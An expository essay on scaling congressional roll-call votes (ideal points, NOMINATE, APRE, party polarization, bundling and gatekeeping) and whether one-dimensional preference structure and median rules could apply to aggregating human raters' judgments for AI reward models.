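# Why one-dimensional voting in legislatures may not carry over to disputes over AI behavior

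## How voting is reduced to one dimension, and why the idea is applied to AI

Political scientists can predict most votes in the United States Congress from one number per member, which gives the member's position on a line from left to right. They estimate these positions from roll-call votes, which record each member's choice by name. Scaling means estimating people's positions on one or more lines from the pattern of their choices.

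Developers of AI systems ask many people to compare AI answers, then have to turn their conflicting judgments into one standard of behavior for the system. This would be much easier if the disagreements lay along one line, as votes in Congress tend to. But the pattern in Congress may come partly from the pressure that parties and leaders put on members, which people comparing two chatbot answers don't face.

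### From votes to positions

Scaling methods assign each person a position, called an ideal point, and assume that a person prefers outcomes closer to it. For example, a senator who most wants to spend $300 billion on defense would prefer $250 billion to $200 billion, and $400 billion to $500 billion. Everson, Valelly and Wiseman use a similar example to introduce ideal points in *NOMINATE and American Political History*, a beginner's guide to the best-known scaling program.

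Members do not announce their ideal points, so the analyst has to infer them from the votes. Everson and colleagues illustrate this with a legislature of three members and two votes. Member A votes yes both times, B votes yes and then no, and C votes no both times. If the members are placed in the order A, B, C, a cut between B and C separates yes from no on the first vote, and a cut between A and B does the same on the second. The analyst can recover this order (or its mirror image) from the votes alone, without knowing the members' parties or what the bills contained. If a fourth member votes no and then yes, no ordering of the four lets one cut per vote sort everyone correctly, so the analyst must either treat one choice as an error or add a second line. A dimension, in this sense, is one of the separate, commonly shared lines of disagreement needed to explain people's choices.

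Real legislators produce plenty of errors, and scaling models therefore deal in probabilities. In the model that Marble and Tyler (2021), in *The Structure of Political Choices*, use, the chance that a person votes yes is

P(yes) = Φ(α + βγ)

The person's ideal point is γ (gamma), which stays the same from one vote to the next. The other two numbers describe the vote. α (alpha) sets how likely someone with an ideal point of zero is to vote yes, and β (beta) sets how sharply the vote separates people along the line and in which direction. Φ (phi) is the cumulative normal curve, which converts any number to a probability, so 0 becomes 0.50, 1 becomes 0.84 and 2 becomes 0.98. On a vote with α = 0 and β = 2, a member at γ = 1 votes yes with probability 0.98, a member at γ = 0 with probability 0.50, and a member at γ = −1 with probability 0.02.

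The formula follows from the spatial picture. Suppose the yes outcome lies at ζ and the no outcome at ψ, and a person at γ dislikes each outcome in proportion to the square of its distance from γ. The advantage of yes over no is then (γ − ψ)² − (γ − ζ)². The γ² terms cancel, which leaves 2(ζ − ψ)γ + (ψ² − ζ²), a linear function of γ. The model adds random personal reasons that follow a normal curve, then divides everything by their spread. In the result, β is the multiplier of γ and α is the remaining term. The probability of a yes vote crosses one half at the midpoint between the two outcomes. With two dimensions, each person has two coordinates and each vote has two β's, and the formula multiplies each coordinate by its β and adds the products. Marble and Tyler give the example of a person at (−1.5, 3.2) in a space whose axes are economic and social conservatism, who leans liberal on economic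 policy and conservative on social policy.

To fit such a model, a computer starts with trial positions for all the members and votes and calculates how probable the recorded choices would be if those positions were right. It then adjusts the positions step by step until no small change makes the recorded choices more probable.

### How well one line fits Congress

*Patterns of Congressional Voting* (Poole and Rosenthal 1990) did this for nearly every roll-call vote from 1789 to 1985, using a program called NOMINATE, which has a slightly different probability curve from the one above. Poole and Rosenthal dropped votes in which the losing side had less than 2.5 percent of the vote, which left 70,234 votes and more than ten million individual choices. One dimension accounted for about 80 percent of the choices, and a second added about three percentage points. In the Senate, with each member's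 position fixed for a whole career, one dimension correctly classified 80.0 percent of choices, two classified 83.6 percent, and three classified 84.1 percent.

The fit was poor from 1815 to 1825 and in the early 1850s. A second dimension mattered consistently from about 1939 to 1970, when southern and northern Democrats disagreed over civil rights. It mattered most often on votes about civil liberties. By 1981–82 the House was close to one-dimensional. Voteview now publishes the scores, and its *About the project* page describes the main dimension through most of American history as liberal versus conservative. It describes a second dimension as capturing divisions within the parties over slavery, currency, nativism, civil rights and lifestyle issues.

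Eighty percent sounds better than it is. Many votes are lopsided, and someone who knew nothing about the senators and simply guessed that each would join the majority would be right 66 percent of the time. Researchers therefore also report the aggregate proportional reduction in error, or APRE, which is the share of minority-side votes that a scaling model accounts for:

APRE = sum over votes of (minority votes − errors) ÷ sum over votes of minority votes

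Suppose a chamber of 100 members holds three votes, with 40, 30 and 30 members on the losing side, and the model misclassifies 10, 5 and 5 choices. The numerator of the APRE is 30 + 25 + 25 = 80, the denominator is 40 + 30 + 30 = 100, and the APRE is 0.80. The model classifies 280 of 300 choices correctly, or 93 percent, but guessing that everyone joins the majority would already get 200 right. For a later two-dimensional scaling of the House and Senate together, covering 92,182 votes, Voteview reports 87.21 percent correct and an APRE of 0.6215. About a third of all choices in that record went to the losing side, so the majority guess would get that third wrong, and the two-dimensional model makes a little over three fifths fewer errors.

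A good one-dimensional fit does not prove that voting has only one dimension, because a single line will always capture part of a two-dimensional disagreement. Poole and Rosenthal calculated that if members were spread evenly over two dimensions and made errors at the observed rate, one line would classify only 69.4 percent of choices correctly, well short of 80 percent. They also scaled the 1977–78 House separately by subject. Members' relative positions on government management and social welfare correlated at 0.91, and those on foreign policy correlated with the other subjects at between 0.72 and 0.80. These correlations are hard to reconcile with a separate dimension for every subject. The 69.4 percent figure depends on the even spread, however, and when members cluster in two distant parties, the number of dimensions looks smaller than it is. Researchers still disagree about the number,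 and Marble and Tyler mention some who put it as high as eight.

### One dimension that predicts little

Marble and Tyler distinguish the number of dimensions from constraint, though people often confuse the two. Constraint is how well a person's choices on some questions predict that person's choices on others. For example, a fiscal conservative may favor generous unemployment benefits because she was once out of work. No shared dimension captures that personal reason, and the more such reasons decide people's choices, the lower the constraint. In regression terms, the number of dimensions is the number of explanatory variables that belong in the equation, and constraint is how much of the variation they explain.

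The number of dimensions and the level of constraint can vary independently. Consider two populations with one dimension each, answering questions on which opinion splits evenly (α = 0). In one population β is 2 on every question, and in the other it is 0.2. Someone who knows nothing about a person's ideal point would give a yes answer a probability of 0.50. Learning that the person is at γ = 1 raises that probability to 0.98 in the first population but only to 0.58 in the second, where the person's position is nearly useless for prediction. Marble and Tyler conclude that American politicians and the American public both fit one dimension, but that constraint is much lower in the public. To predict what people would think of a new AI answer from their positions on a line, a developer would need both one dimension and high constraint.

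### What raters do

A rater is a person who scores or compares AI outputs. In the usual arrangement, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe, the rater sees a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. The developer collects many such marks and trains a reward model on them, that is, a model that predicts which outputs people prefer. It assigns each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores until the gap between them matches how often raters choose one answer over the other:

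P(answer 1 preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

σ (sigma) is an S-shaped curve much like Φ. Further training then pushes the language model toward answers with high scores.

Unlike the formula for votes, this one has no γ. It includes a number for each answer but none for the rater, so it treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a common standard. Even when raters want different things, training must settle on one score per answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the resulting scores follow the Borda count, an old voting rule that ranks each option by how often people prefer it to the alternatives. As Halpern and colleagues present the theorem, it holds for an idealized case in which comparisons are unlimited and each answer can be given any score.

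For example, suppose three raters rank answers a, b, c in that order, and two rank them b, c, a. Answer a beats each rival by three raters to two, for an average of 0.6. Answer b gets 0.4 against a and 1.0 against c, for an average of 0.7. The rule therefore scores b highest, although a majority prefers a. Raters can also gain by misreporting their rankings under this rule. If two of the three raters in the majority falsely place b last, its average drops to 0.5 and a wins.

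Some AI researchers already model differences between individual users. Systems that adapt to each user rarely have enough data to fit a separate model for each person. Halpern and colleagues describe the common solution: give every user a position in a shared space of few dimensions, and estimate that position from a handful of the user's choices. This closely resembles scaling, which estimates legislators' positions from their votes. How well it can work depends on whether a few dimensions are enough to capture the differences between users.

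### What a single line would make possible

Suppose three raters rank three answers a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b. Each rater is consistent, yet a majority prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. Whichever answer the developer picks, there is another that two of the three raters prefer. These majority cycles cause many of the paradoxes in the theory of voting. One famous way to exclude them is to show that the options can be ordered on a line so that each voter prefers options nearer their own position.

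Raters have single-peaked preferences when the options lie on a line and each rater has a favorite point and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) explains that if these raters are ordered by their favorites, the median rater's favorite beats every other option in a majority vote. The median rater and everyone to the right prefer it to any option further left, and together they make up a majority. The median rater and everyone to the left also form a majority, and they prefer it to any option further right. With an odd number of raters, the full majority ranking also has no cycles.

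Choosing the median favorite also gives nobody a reason to lie. A rater to the left of the median changes nothing by claiming to be further left, and claiming to be on the right can only leave the outcome where it is or move it further from what she wants. In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, Moulin (1980) proved that among rules in which each person reports only a favorite, every rule that is efficient, treats people alike and resists manipulation takes the median of the reported favorites and some fixed ballots.

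Without such structure, a training method that is safe from manipulation may serve raters poorly. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that one dishonest rater can, in the worst case, make the output of an existing training method almost arbitrarily poor for the group. It then uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result on manipulation in voting, to show that without further assumptions, any training method that is safe from manipulation will in the worst case give a group of k raters at most 1/k of the average benefit that the best policy would give. The paper's own method estimates each rater's preferences and takes a median of the estimates, which is approximately safe from manipulation under added assumptions about the data and the range of possible policies.

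Fitting preferences on a line would not be enough, because the developer would also have to use the right rule to combine them. In the Borda example, the five raters have single-peaked preferences on the line a, b, c, and the median rater's favorite is a, but the standard reward model ranks b first. The benefit of having one dimension may also be smaller than the theory suggests, since majority cycles seem to be rare in real elections, according to several studies that Elkind and colleagues cite. Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014) also point out in *Polarization and Ideology* that the median voter exists when there is exactly one dimension and generally disappears with the slightest trace of a second. A one-dimensional model that classifies 85 percent of choices correctly does not meet the condition of exactly one dimension.

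### When the middle answer is the worst one

Raters' preferences need not be single-peaked, even if the raters differ along only one dimension. Suppose a rater's liking for an answer is q + wf, where q is the answer's quality, f is its slant and w is the rater's leaning. Someone asks a chatbot about a contested policy and gets three answers: a good one slanted left (f = −1, q = 0), a good one slanted right (f = +1, q = 0) and a neutral one that is evasive and badly written (f = 0, q = −1). Four raters differ only in w.

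| Rater's leaning w | Left answer | Neutral answer | Right answer | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | −1 | −2 | Right |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | Neutral |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | Neutral |
| 2 | −2 | −1 | 2 | Left |

Each of the three answers is some rater's last choice. Elkind and colleagues note that when preferences are single-peaked, only the two ends of the line can be anyone's last choice. No ordering of these three answers therefore makes the preferences single-peaked. This happens because the neutral answer is bad, so both raters near the center rank it last.

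The raters can still be ordered from left to right by their value of w. The difference in how much a rater likes any two answers is (q₁ − q₂) + w(f₁ − f₂), which changes sign at most once as w rises, so each pair of answers swaps places at most once from the leftmost rater to the rightmost. Such preferences are called single-crossing, and Elkind and colleagues prove that with an odd number of raters, the majority ranking is the median rater's ranking. For example, if a fifth rater is added at w = 0.1, who ranks the answers right, left, neutral, the majority of the five ranks them the same way. Cycles are still impossible. Choosing the median rater's favorite also remains safe from manipulation, as long as any false report leaves the whole set of rankings single-crossing.

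The difference in liking has the same form as α + βγ in the model of votes, with w in place of γ. So a scaling model that fits raters well is evidence that the raters can be ordered by a single leaning, but it does not establish that the answers lie on a line with a sensible compromise in the middle.

### The inference from legislatures to raters

The case for expecting one dimension among raters, and for making use of it, has the following steps.

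1. One dimension accounts for most recorded choices in Congress.
2. It does so because people's judgments on separate questions line up along a shared left-right dimension, and this is as true outside legislatures as inside them.
3. Raters draw on the same judgments when they disagree about AI answers.
4. One dimension will therefore account for most disagreement among raters.
5. Where that is so, and preferences are single-peaked or at least single-crossing, a median rule combines judgments without cycles and without rewarding misreporting.
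6. Developers can therefore combine raters' judgments with a median rule.

The main objection is to step 2, the claim that Congress looks one-dimensional because political judgments in general do. Legislatures have at least three features that could make many separate disagreements look like one. Party discipline is pressure on members to vote with their party whatever their own view, so a member's votes on farm subsidies and abortion line up even if the member's opinions do not. Agenda control is the power to decide which proposals are put to a vote, and leaders can use it to keep back questions that would split their own side. Everson and colleagues quote Joseph Bruno, who as majority leader of the New York Senate defended tight control on the ground that 212 legislators would otherwise bring "212 different agendas". Bundling makes members accept or reject separate issues together, so a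 yes vote hides what they thought of each part. Roberts, Smith and Haptonstahl, in *The Dimensionality of Congressional Voting Reconsidered*, found more complicated patterns within single bills than in votes pooled across many.

Poole and Rosenthal's own history partly supports the objection. Their model fitted badly in only two periods, both when a major party collapsed, and some of its best fits were around 1900, when party leadership was strong. They also remark that loyalty to a party and loyalty to an ideology produce much the same voting record, so the main dimension can be read as either one. Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks argue that standard scaling cannot distinguish party teamwork from ideology at all.

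Poole and Rosenthal, however, checked whether voting in Congress looks one-dimensional only because Congress votes on a narrow range of subjects. They found no meaningful link between the variety of subjects in a Congress and how much a second dimension helps explain its votes. This counts against a crude version of the argument that a limited agenda produces the pattern, but the test leaves out proposals that leaders never let reach the floor. A more general reply is that ideology organizes political opinion with or without whips and committee chairs. In Poole and Rosenthal's example, knowing that a politician wants a higher minimum wage is enough to predict, fairly reliably, their views on many seemingly unrelated issues.

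People who rate AI answers have no party whip and no seat to lose. Someone else chooses which prompts and answers they see, but not to hold a coalition together. Some weak bundling remains, since each answer mixes accuracy, tone, length and slant, and the rater has to judge them together. But an answer bundles far less than a budget bill does, and the rater's next comparison may be unrelated to the last. If party discipline, agenda control and bundling produce much of the one-dimensional pattern in Congress, then the congressional record gives little reason to expect the same pattern among raters. This would not show that raters disagree along many dimensions, or that they have no common dimension at all. Evidence for either claim would have to come from people who choose without those pressures.

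## Simulated legislatures: how party division and bundled bills hide separate issues

Researchers can't remove parties from Congress to see how voting changes, but they can simulate a legislature, set its members' views in advance, and check whether scaling recovers them. Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks did this to test whether a good one-dimensional fit shows that members disagree along one dimension. They found that it doesn't when the legislature has two distant parties, even if no member takes orders from a leader.

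### How the simulations work

Each simulated chamber has 101 members, about the size of the Senate, split 51 to 50 between two parties. Members hold positions on between 1 and 20 separate policy dimensions, which might stand for issues such as civil liberties, crime, or national security. On most dimensions, the two parties have the same average position, and their members scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1. On one to four dimensions, the party averages are a distance D apart, where D ranges from 0 to 7. Within a party, a member's position on one dimension does not predict her position on any other.

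The program then creates bills by picking a status quo and a proposal for each vote at random from a large ball around the center of the policy space, so no leader or committee influences what comes to the floor. Each member compares how far the two points are from her own position and will probably vote for the nearer one. The probability follows the same cumulative normal curve as in Marble and Tyler's model. For each chamber, the program generates 5,000 votes and keeps a random 525 in which the losing side has more than 3 percent of the members, because 525 is the average number of roll calls in a Senate between 1945 and 2010.

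Aldrich and colleagues ran 3,600 of these simulations and scaled the results with a version of NOMINATE, using one to four dimensions. They recorded the APRE (the share of minority-side votes that the model accounts for) and how much each added dimension raised it. Political scientists usually infer that there are few dimensions when one dimension has a high APRE and more dimensions add almost nothing, but this is a judgment because no formal test is in common use. The study compared its results with the range from the real Senate between 1945 and 2010.

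### From fifteen issues to one line

When D is 0, scaling works as intended. A one-dimensional model fits as well as it does in the real Senate only if the true number of dimensions is between one and three, and the fit worsens quickly beyond three. So in a population without distant camps, a good one-dimensional fit is evidence that there are few dimensions.

As D increases, one dimension accounts for more and more of the votes, and the gain from adding others shrinks toward zero. This happens whether the chamber has one, seven or fifteen dimensions. By about D = 3, the typical fifteen-dimensional chamber produces results in the same range as the real Senate's, which researchers commonly read as showing one or two dimensions. Yet the parties in the simulated chamber differ on at most four of its fifteen dimensions. In some runs the fit stays clearly lower, and in all of those the parties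 differ on only one dimension.

Suppose there are fifteen dimensions, and the two parties' averages are 3 units apart on four of them. On each of those four, each party's average is 1.5 from the center, so the gap between parties adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the variance of members' positions. Scatter within parties adds 1. Positions on any two of these four issues therefore have a correlation of 2.25 ÷ 3.25 = 0.69 across the chamber, but zero within either party.

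The line from one party's average position to the other's has length 3 × √4 = 6, so the variance along it is 3² + 1 = 10. The variance is 1 in each of the fourteen directions at right angles to it. The party line therefore accounts for 10 of the 24 units of variance, or 42 percent, while each of the other fourteen directions accounts for about 4 percent. Scaling finds the line that best accounts for the votes, which here is the line between the parties. If the parties differ on only one issue, that line accounts for 3.25 of 17.25 units, or 19 percent, which is consistent with the weaker results in those runs.

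A separation of 3 is not extreme for Congress. Aldrich and colleagues compare it with the Senate of 1959–1961, perhaps the least polarized since the Second World War, whose scores resemble a simulated D of 3 or 4. This comparison somewhat favors their argument, because the Senate scores measure the gap along a single recovered line. In a simulation with four dividing issues, the gap along that line is twice the gap on each issue, so a gap of 3 or 4 would correspond to a D of only 1.5 or 2. But later Senates were much further apart.

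Votes on civil rights and abortion in Congress once fell outside the main left-right dimension and now fit it well. This may mean that members came to see these issues as part of one ideology. The simulation results suggest another possible explanation, that the parties simply took opposite sides on these issues. That would make the votes fit the main dimension even if members' views on the separate issues remained unconnected. Aldrich and colleagues also cite research by the political scientist Frances Lee, who found that many votes with no apparent ideological content, such as votes on how to distribute federal money, fit the same dimension when they divide the parties.

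### Scaling each party alone

If the gap between the parties hides other issues, looking inside each party should reveal them. In the example above, the variance within a party is 1 in all fifteen directions, so no single direction stands out. Aldrich and colleagues scaled the same simulated votes separately for each party, leaving out votes on which that party was unanimous or nearly so. The fit within parties barely changed as D increased, and it suggested few dimensions only when there were few. In one case, with four true dimensions and strong polarization, the results pointed to about three.

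They then applied this within-group test to the Senate from 1945 to 2010. When they scaled all senators together, a one-dimensional model fit the votes better over the decades, and by the end of the period a second dimension added almost nothing. But when they scaled Democrats and Republicans separately, they found very little trend toward one dimension, and the number of dimensions within parties may have grown slightly. Together, these results looked more like those from a simulated chamber with five dimensions and growing polarization than like those from a chamber with one dimension.

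One possible explanation is that the within-party analysis used different votes, since it had to drop those on which a party voted together. Aldrich and colleagues checked this by scaling the whole Senate using only the votes that remained in each party's analysis, and they report nearly identical results.

Their other assumptions are harder to check. The simulations treat votes that split a party as a random sample of the disagreements within it, but party leaders have reasons to keep some of those disagreements from coming to a vote. The test would also mislead if votes depended only on party and chance. Scaling within a party would then find no dominant dimension, and a researcher might mistake noise for many dimensions. Aldrich and colleagues think the voting record is evidence against this, because senators keep fairly stable positions within their own parties over time.

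The simulated parties keep the same internal spread however far apart they move, but members of each real party may also have become more alike. If so, differences along the main dimension would explain less of the remaining disagreement within each party, and members' personal reasons would explain more. Constraint within the party, as the previous section uses the term, would fall without any new dimension appearing. The Senate results are good evidence that the one-dimensional fit comes in large part from the gap between parties, but weaker evidence about how many other dimensions there are.

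One-dimensional scores can still be useful for prediction despite the simulation results. Aldrich and colleagues accept that one or two dimensions predict a great deal of what legislators do.

### Packages that merge two issues

In these simulations, members vote on each proposal by its distance from their own position, and nobody chooses which issues go together. Bundling can hide a dimension even in a chamber with no parties. Suppose members hold independent views on two issues, for or against (+1 or −1), so that a quarter of them hold each combination. In one version, they vote on each issue separately, twice. In the other, they vote on four packages, each combining the "for" side of both issues. Members who favor only one half of a package flip a coin each time.

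| Views on the two issues | Two votes on each issue | Four votes on packages |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | yes, yes, yes, yes | always yes |
| +1, −1 | yes, yes, no, no | coin flip each time |
| −1, +1 | no, no, yes, yes | coin flip each time |
| −1, −1 | no, no, no, no | always no |

The eigenvalues of the matrix of correlations between every pair of votes show how many dimensions the votes have. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the variation in the votes lies along one independent line, and with four votes the eigenvalues add up to four. When members vote on the issues separately, two votes on the same issue correlate at 1 and votes on different issues correlate at 0. The eigenvalues are then 2, 2, 0 and 0, so there are two equally important dimensions and no noise.

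With packages, half the members vote the same way every time and the other half vote at random, so every pair of votes correlates at 0.5. The largest eigenvalue is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, and the other three are 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A common rule of thumb, which Aldrich and colleagues trace to Kaiser (1960), keeps only dimensions with eigenvalues above 1. This rule gives two dimensions for the separate votes and one for the packages, although the members' opinions are the same in both cases.

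Scaling the package votes would also place members with views (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) at the same middle position, because both groups vote yes about half the time. They would look like moderates even though they disagree with each other on both issues.

The votes would look one-dimensional even without the coin flips. If each mixed member instead always voted on whichever of the two issues they cared about more, every member would vote the same way on all four packages. The eigenvalues would then be 4, 0, 0 and 0, without the noise that might have warned the analyst.

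Bundling hides an issue only when the packages consistently join the same sides. If two of four packages pair "for" on the first issue with "for" on the second, and the other two pair "for" on the first with "against" on the second, votes on packages of the same type still correlate at 0.5, but votes on packages of different types correlate at 0. The eigenvalues are 1.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and both issues are visible again, with some noise. Party platforms provide the stable pattern needed to hide an issue. In a review of Poole and Rosenthal's book on Congress, the Independent Institute, an American think tank, says they attribute most of the bundling to competition between parties.

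AI answers usually bundle traits less consistently than bills bundle issues. A long answer may lean left in one comparison and right in the next, so an analyst can separate the effect of length from that of slant. But if a model's cautious answers also tended to lean left, the ratings would mix caution with politics, as votes on bundled bills mix separate issues.

### Bills that never reach the floor

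A legislature can also hide disagreements by never voting on them. In Congress, a committee can often keep a bill in its area from reaching the floor, a power known as gatekeeping. Snyder (1992), in *Committee Power, Structure-Induced Equilibria, and Roll Call Voting*, argued that gatekeeping distorts what roll-call votes reveal. Structure-induced equilibria are outcomes that a legislature's rules keep stable, even though members' preferences on several issues would otherwise allow majorities to keep replacing one outcome with another. The same rules can make floor votes look one-dimensional even when members disagree along several dimensions.

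Talbert and Potoski (2002), in *Setting the Legislative Agenda*, quote Snyder's estimate that a well-chosen single line would correctly classify 78 to 87 percent of floor votes even if the policy space had two to four dimensions. That roughly matches the fit in most studies of Congress, but it is far above Poole and Rosenthal's 69.4 percent for one line in a two-dimensional chamber, so the two estimates must rest on different assumptions about members or the votes they cast.

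*Using Roll Call Estimates to Test Models of Politics* (Clinton 2012) describes a model in which gatekeeping removes information even with a single issue. Suppose the chamber's median member is at 0 and the committee is at 0.5. If the committee lets a bill through, the chamber will move policy to 0. When current policy is at 0.3, the committee is only 0.2 away from what it wants, and a move to 0 would leave it 0.5 away, so it blocks the bill. It blocks any change for the same reason whenever current policy lies between 0 and 1.

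A vote between current policy and 0 would divide members at the halfway point. Blocking these bills therefore removes every vote that would have divided members between 0 and 0.5. Members in that range always vote together, except for random errors, so scaling cannot tell them apart. With several issues the loss could be greater, because a committee that blocked every bill on its subject would remove that subject from the voting record.

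Snyder also raised a problem for research on committees. Political scientists had used scores based on floor votes to test whether committee members' views differ from those of the whole chamber. But if committees help decide which votes take place, those scores partly depend on the committees' power, which the researchers are trying to study.

Clinton's own simulations suggest that agenda control often distorts estimates of members' positions only slightly. He placed 51 legislators on one line, generated votes under different rules for who controls the agenda, and estimated the legislators' positions from those votes. The estimates correlated with the true positions at 0.96 or higher in every case. The distortion was greatest when members made almost no voting errors, because errors help separate members who would otherwise be tied when some votes are never held. But the simulations had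 only one dimension, so they cannot show whether agenda control hides others.

Rosenthal (1991), in *The Unidimensional Congress Is Not the Result of Selective Gatekeeping*, rejected Snyder's explanation. Poole and Rosenthal later called the general worry about selection "logically correct but empirically irrelevant", arguing that Congress records votes on a wide enough range of matters. Ainsley, Carrubba and colleagues (2020), in *Roll-Call Vote Selection*, are less confident about legislatures in general. They examined the rules of 145 legislative chambers and found that only 18 record every vote by name. They then simulated legislators who request recorded votes to publicize their positions. When a realistic share of votes was recorded, the records gave misleading estimates of the number of dimensions. Having many recorded votes did not help if they were a small share of the total.

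Talbert and Potoski looked for the missing dimensions at an earlier stage, when members decide which bills to cosponsor. In the Congresses of 1993 to 1996, they found three to five dimensions in cosponsorship but only one in floor votes. Besides the familiar party division, members divided over crime, foreign affairs and civil rights, over agriculture and the environment, and over fiscal policy. This pattern would be expected if committees and parties package or filter issues before bills reach the floor. The comparison is imperfect, though, because members choose whether to cosponsor at all, and Clinton points out that standard scaling can mislead when people have strategic reasons for taking part in some decisions and not others.

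### Raters from a divided public

Bundling and gatekeeping support the objection that Congress may look one-dimensional for reasons that do not apply to raters. The party simulations support it only in part, because polarized preferences were enough to produce the one-dimensional pattern without whips or agenda control. Raters from a polarized public could therefore look one-dimensional too, even if nobody tells them how to choose.

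Party pressure can produce the same record, because Clinton describes a pressured legislator's estimated position as the true position plus the effect of the pressure. Ratings are easier to interpret in this respect. Raters have no party whip, so a wide gap between two groups of raters would more likely reflect their own judgments, whatever shaped those judgments.

A pool of raters would look more one-dimensional if the gap between its groups were wider. With fifteen issues and two equal groups that lie 1 apart on four of them, the line between the groups accounts for only 2 of 16 units of variance, or 12.5 percent, compared with 42 percent when they lie 3 apart. The choice of prompts would also matter. The simulated bills draw on every dimension, but a set of prompts about recipes and spreadsheets might never touch the issues that divide the groups.

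A developer could run the within-group test on raters by asking which party they support and scaling each party's supporters separately. If one line fitted all the raters together well but fitted each group poorly, and adding a second line improved the fit within groups, the original line would mostly reflect the gap between the groups. The groups should come from a separate question, because sorting raters by their position on the estimated line would use the same ratings to create the groups and to test them.

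The result would matter for a median rule. In a pool of 51 raters on one side and 50 on the other, with a wide gap between them, the median rater is the most moderate member of the larger group. If two members of that group left, the median would move across the gap to the other side. And if the groups differed on only four of fifteen issues, the median rater's place in the middle of the scale that separates the parties would not be a reason to expect that rater to be in the middle on the other eleven.

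## Real legislatures: what happens when votes are small or parties are weak

Simulations show that parties and packaged bills can hide separate issues, but only real voting records can show how often this happens. Some researchers have scaled congressional votes one bill or one subject at a time. Others have studied legislatures where parties were weak or absent, to see whether members still lined up from left to right.

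### One bill at a time

A standard scaling of Congress pools all the recorded votes of two years or more. In *The Dimensionality of Congressional Voting Reconsidered*, Roberts, Smith and Haptonstahl scaled votes from 1955 to 2008 separately by bill or policy area. They used optimal classification, which positions members and the cuts between yea and nay votes to misclassify as few choices as possible, and measured how much each added dimension reduced errors. In both chambers, most major bills and policy areas needed more than one dimension. The more votes they pooled, the fewer dimensions they found and the more the liberal-conservative line seemed to dominate.

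Pooling can have this effect even if the scaling method makes no mistakes. Suppose a chamber votes ten times on each of 20 bills. On each bill, five votes divide members from left to right, and the other five divide them over an issue specific to that bill, such as which crops to subsidize. Members' views on these 21 questions are unrelated, and nobody votes at random. Within one bill, the correlations between votes give two eigenvalues of 5, so the two dimensions matter equally. Across all 200 votes, the left-right dimension has an eigenvalue of 100, or 50 percent of the variation, while each of the other 20 dimensions has an eigenvalue of 5, or 2.5 percent. A researcher looking at the pooled votes would probably decide that one dimension was enough, although half the votes had nothing to do with it.

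The pooled and bill-by-bill results can therefore both be right. Senators' positions on one dimension may show which of them usually vote together but poorly predict how they will vote on crop subsidies. The bill-by-bill result is more useful to a developer who wants to predict how raters will judge answers about farm policy.

When there are few votes, extra dimensions can fit noise. Suppose 100 members toss a coin on each of two votes, and 25 members end up with each of the four possible records. A one-dimensional model can classify three of these groups correctly but gets one vote wrong for each member of the fourth, which makes 25 errors. Each vote splits 50 to 50, so there are 100 minority-side votes and the APRE is 0.75. A two-dimensional model gives each vote its own axis, makes no errors and raises the APRE to 1, even though the votes were random. The effect shrinks as the number of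 votes grows, so a bill with 15 votes should be compared with 15 votes taken from many different bills, not with a whole Congress. Another safeguard is held-out prediction, which tests a model on choices that were not used to fit it.

The subjects that don't fit the main dimension make political sense, which is some evidence that they are more than noise. Ringenberg (2012), in *Dimensionality in Congressional Voting*, reports that Crespin and Rohde (2010) found distinct voting patterns on military spending, foreign affairs and agriculture within appropriations, the bills that fund the government. Appropriations might be expected to fit a single dimension, since members are mostly deciding whether to spend more or less. Foreign affairs also stood apart from the main party division in Talbert and Potoski's cosponsorship data. Ringenberg cites Dougherty and colleagues (2010) as a further challenge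 to the one-dimensional view.

Ringenberg's own test uses House votes from 1953 to 2003 and a two-dimensional scaling. In the two-dimensional version of the formula for votes, members have an even chance of voting yes along the line α + β₁γ₁ + β₂γ₂ = 0. The line's angle shows how much each dimension matters. If β₂ is 0, the line is vertical, and only a member's left-right position counts. If β₁ and β₂ are equal, the line lies at 45 degrees, and both positions count equally. Ringenberg checked whether the line tilts on subjects where members have regional or personal reasons to break with their usual side. The one-dimensional model performed poorly on many of these subjects. Abortion became more important over the period, while civil rights stopped forming a dimension of its own.

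Such a subject got onto the record during the passage of Barack Obama's health care law. About 40 moderate Democrats refused to let the House take up the bill unless it ruled out public money for abortions. Speaker Nancy Pelosi needed them, so she had to allow a vote on the Stupak–Pitts amendment, the most restrictive proposal available. It passed with the votes of 64 Democrats. Two of them, David Obey and James Oberstar, were committee chairmen who strongly supported the health care bill and had overall voting scores to the left of Obama's. If Pelosi had not needed the moderates, she could have kept the amendment off the floor, and that Congress's voting record would have looked a little more one-dimensional.

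Scaling each subject separately doesn't show whether a member's position differs between subjects, because a score of 0.3 on farm votes and 0.6 on defense votes may be on different scales. *Multiple Ideal Points* (Moser, Rodríguez and Lofland, 2021) presents a model that puts the subjects on a common scale. It replaces the single ideal point γ with γₖ, the member's position on subject k, and allows a member to hold the same position on some subjects and different ones on others. The model estimates which members hold the same position across subjects and uses them to align the scales. If every member does, the model reduces to the ordinary formula with one γ per person. A researcher can therefore test the one-dimensional account person by person, and the same method would suit raters who judge answers on several topics.

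### Does party pressure move votes?

Separating votes by subject doesn't explain why members of a party vote together on the rest. They may agree, or their leaders may pressure them. If leaders apply pressure, a Democrat and a Republican with the same ideal point should sometimes vote differently. McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal (2001), in *The Hunt for Party Discipline in Congress*, tested for this in House votes from 1947 to 1998 by giving each party its own cutting line. Using two lines instead of one improved the fit only marginally at best.

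The same article contains evidence against the apparent conclusion that party discipline has little to do with the one-dimensional pattern. McCarty and colleagues examined members who changed parties and found that discipline affects where a member's ideal point is located, so each member's score would already include any constant pressure from party leaders.

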